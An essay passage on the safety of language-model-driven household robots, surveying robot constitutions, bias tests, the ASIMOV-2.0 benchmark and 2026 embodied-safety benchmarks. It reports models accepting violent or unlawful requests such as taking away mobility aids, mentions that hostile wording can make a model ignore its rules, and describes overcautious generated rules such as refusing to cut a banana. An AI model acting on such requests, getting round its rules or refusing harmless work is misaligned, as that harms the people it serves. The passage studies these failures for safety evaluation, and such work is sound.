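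Specific rules can also have unintended effects. In a live demonstration, a model ruled out anyone cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. One generated rule barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a hospital might want that rule, and they recommend that people edit a constitution for each place where robots will use it. That is sensible, but a family is less able to do this than a hospital.

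### A cup of coffee

Suppose a father who is busy cooking tells a household robot, "Give Mia the cup on the counter." Mia is three. He means her juice, but the robot's camera shows only a cup of hot coffee.

Asimov's first law would stop the robot from handing Mia the coffee only if the model worked out that the drink is hot and that she is too young to hold it. AutoRT's constitution doesn't depend on either judgement, because it bars any task involving a person, so the robot would refuse to bring her either the coffee or the juice. One of the constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated is more useful in a home. It tells the robot to avoid actions that could cause harm and to ask when an instruction is unclear, so the robot could ask the father which cup he meant. But if the model missed the steam, the instruction would seem clear and the robot would have no reason to ask.

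Suppose the robot refuses and Mia reaches for the coffee herself. Asimov's ban on inaction requires the robot to act, most obviously by moving the cup, while AutoRT's version allows it to do nothing. A quick, steady robot should probably move the cup, but a clumsy one might spill coffee on her and should call her father instead. The right rule therefore depends on how well the robot moves, which its makers can learn only by testing it.

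The limits in the control software don't fully protect Mia either. A force limit would stop the arm from bruising her, but the robot could still pour coffee on her without touching her. A low speed limit near people would make a spill less likely. So would a limit on how far the robot may tilt a full cup, if an engineer had thought to include one and the robot could tell that the cup was full.

### Discrimination and harmful requests

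*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models would make a robot treat different people. The researchers used a common method in which a robot has a fixed list of options and the language model calculates how likely each one is to complete a sentence. For example, the options for a sentence about a factory robot's trust in a person were "low", "medium" and "high". The researchers changed only the description of the person in the sentence, varying gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

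The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a robot's own computer. GPT-3.5 assigned a probability above 70% to "low" trust for people described as mute or as "gypsy". Mistral assigned a probability of at least 70% to "high" security risk for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people. GPT-3.5 also predicted that a "gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not a Romani person's, although the two words refer to the same people. The results didn't always disadvantage minorities. Both models gave low rescue priority to some privileged groups, such as white and able-bodied people.

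In other tests, the researchers gave models free-form instructions, and every model accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful requests, such as taking away people's mobility aids. People can also word hostile instructions to make a model disregard its written rules, so these rules can't be the only protection.

The discrimination test assumes that the robot's software includes a person's ethnicity or disability in its request to the model. The software could do this by design, or because the robot learned the information in conversation. A developer can reduce the problem by leaving such details out and by never asking a model to guess who is dangerous. A constitution helps less, because checking one action at a time would probably miss discrimination. For example, standing two metres from a visitor looks fine unless someone notices that the robot stands closer to everyone else.

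GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are now several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about the models that makers would choose in 2026. Later ASIMOV tests covered much newer models, but they dealt with injuries and physical limits, not discrimination. The discrimination test needs only sentences and no robot, so a maker could easily repeat it on any new model, and a buyer would be right to ask for the results.

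### Knowing the danger and respecting it

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) compared AI models' knowledge of danger with their ability to apply it. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images. Five people rated each scenario and video, and the researchers dropped those on which the raters disagreed too much.

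| What the model had to do | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge whether an action makes an injury more or less likely | About 74% correct for the top models |
| Recognize the risk in a video | 40 points lower than in text for GPT-5, 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 |
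| Name the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point to objects in an image that a given robot may handle | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

In the last test, a model might be told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kg, then asked to point to everything in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Pointing to even one forbidden object counted as a violation. In one case, the robot had a simple clamp and had to avoid any grip that would let an off-centre object swing loose, but all three leading models chose an unsafe grip. Models had the most trouble with rules about the shape and type of gripper, which a robot needs to get right whenever it picks something up.

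The video result is also less reassuring than it looks, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres in half a second. The models answered questions about a finished clip, whereas a robot would have to act before the accident. Robots often need small, fast models, but GPT-5's "mini" version was about 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming injuries.

These faults seem at least partly fixable. After Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 more images, with worked examples that listed each object and checked it against the rule, it broke the rules less often than any of the other models. The leading models of 2025 have since had several successors, so today's scores are probably better. But all of these tests end with an answer or a point on a picture, so they don't measure whether a robot that answers correctly can also move a cup without dropping it.

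### From answers to movements

Tests published in 2026 come closer to measuring what a robot does. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule-following don't show whether a model understands a hazard. They built 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. The longer tasks matter because a plan can start safely and go wrong later. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an earlier test in which AI agents detected hazards but failed to make safe plans over a long series of actions.

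Other tests examine how the robot moves. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) starts from 66 simulated tasks and adds hazards without changing the goal, so a robot might have to move the same object past something hot. Its 13 categories of danger include excessive force, contradictory instructions and a blocked camera view. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) distinguishes completing a task from completing it safely. A robot that delivers juice after knocking a knife off the counter would pass a test that measures only task completion.

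*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports a tension between how well models handle new situations and how safely they act. It tested eight vision-language-action models on physical safety and two other models on reasoning about safety, so it is hard to say how much more safely any one model answers than it acts. To measure that gap, testers would have to give the same model both kinds of test, preferably in the same situations.

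*From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, points out that resetting a simulated trial doesn't show whether a robot could recover physically. The simulator removes spilled coffee before the next attempt, but a robot in a real kitchen has to notice the wet floor and the crying child, and its next movement could make things worse.

### Whether to wait before using these models in homes

Homes are already dangerous. Jindal and colleagues cite figures from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, that put preventable deaths in the United States at nearly 250,000 in 2023, and more than half of such deaths typically happen in homes. A robot that noticed a child with a pill in his mouth could save a life just by calling out. Delaying capable robots would also leave people who can't lift a cup by themselves dependent on others for longer.

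But homes lack most of what protected people during AutoRT's trials. Families don't clear away every sharp object, and no trained supervisor watches the robot. The standard that ISO is drafting for balancing robots won't cover homes either.

A small error rate would also matter more as sales grew. Suppose a robot does 20 tasks a day and one task in 100,000 is dangerous. A single household would see a dangerous act about once in 14 years, but 100,000 households would see 20 a day. Most of these acts might injure nobody. Testers would need about 300,000 tasks in a row without a dangerous act to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. That would take more than two years at the pace of AutoRT's fleet, and testers could have to start again with a new AI model.

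Makers can't do all of that before every update, so they will have to combine simulation, fewer physical trials and limits that don't depend on the model. The amount of testing required should depend on what the robot can do. A camera that only gives warnings could come first because it can't spill or drop anything, though the video scores suggest it would miss many dangers. A light, slow robot that tidies toys could follow once its force and speed limits pass an independent test.

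Makers should not sell robots that carry hot liquids, use knives or lift people until an outside tester has measured, for that specific model and body, the gap between the dangers the robot can identify and those it avoids. The tester could put the robot in a mock kitchen with a child-sized dummy, ask it which actions would be dangerous there, and then count how often it takes them anyway.
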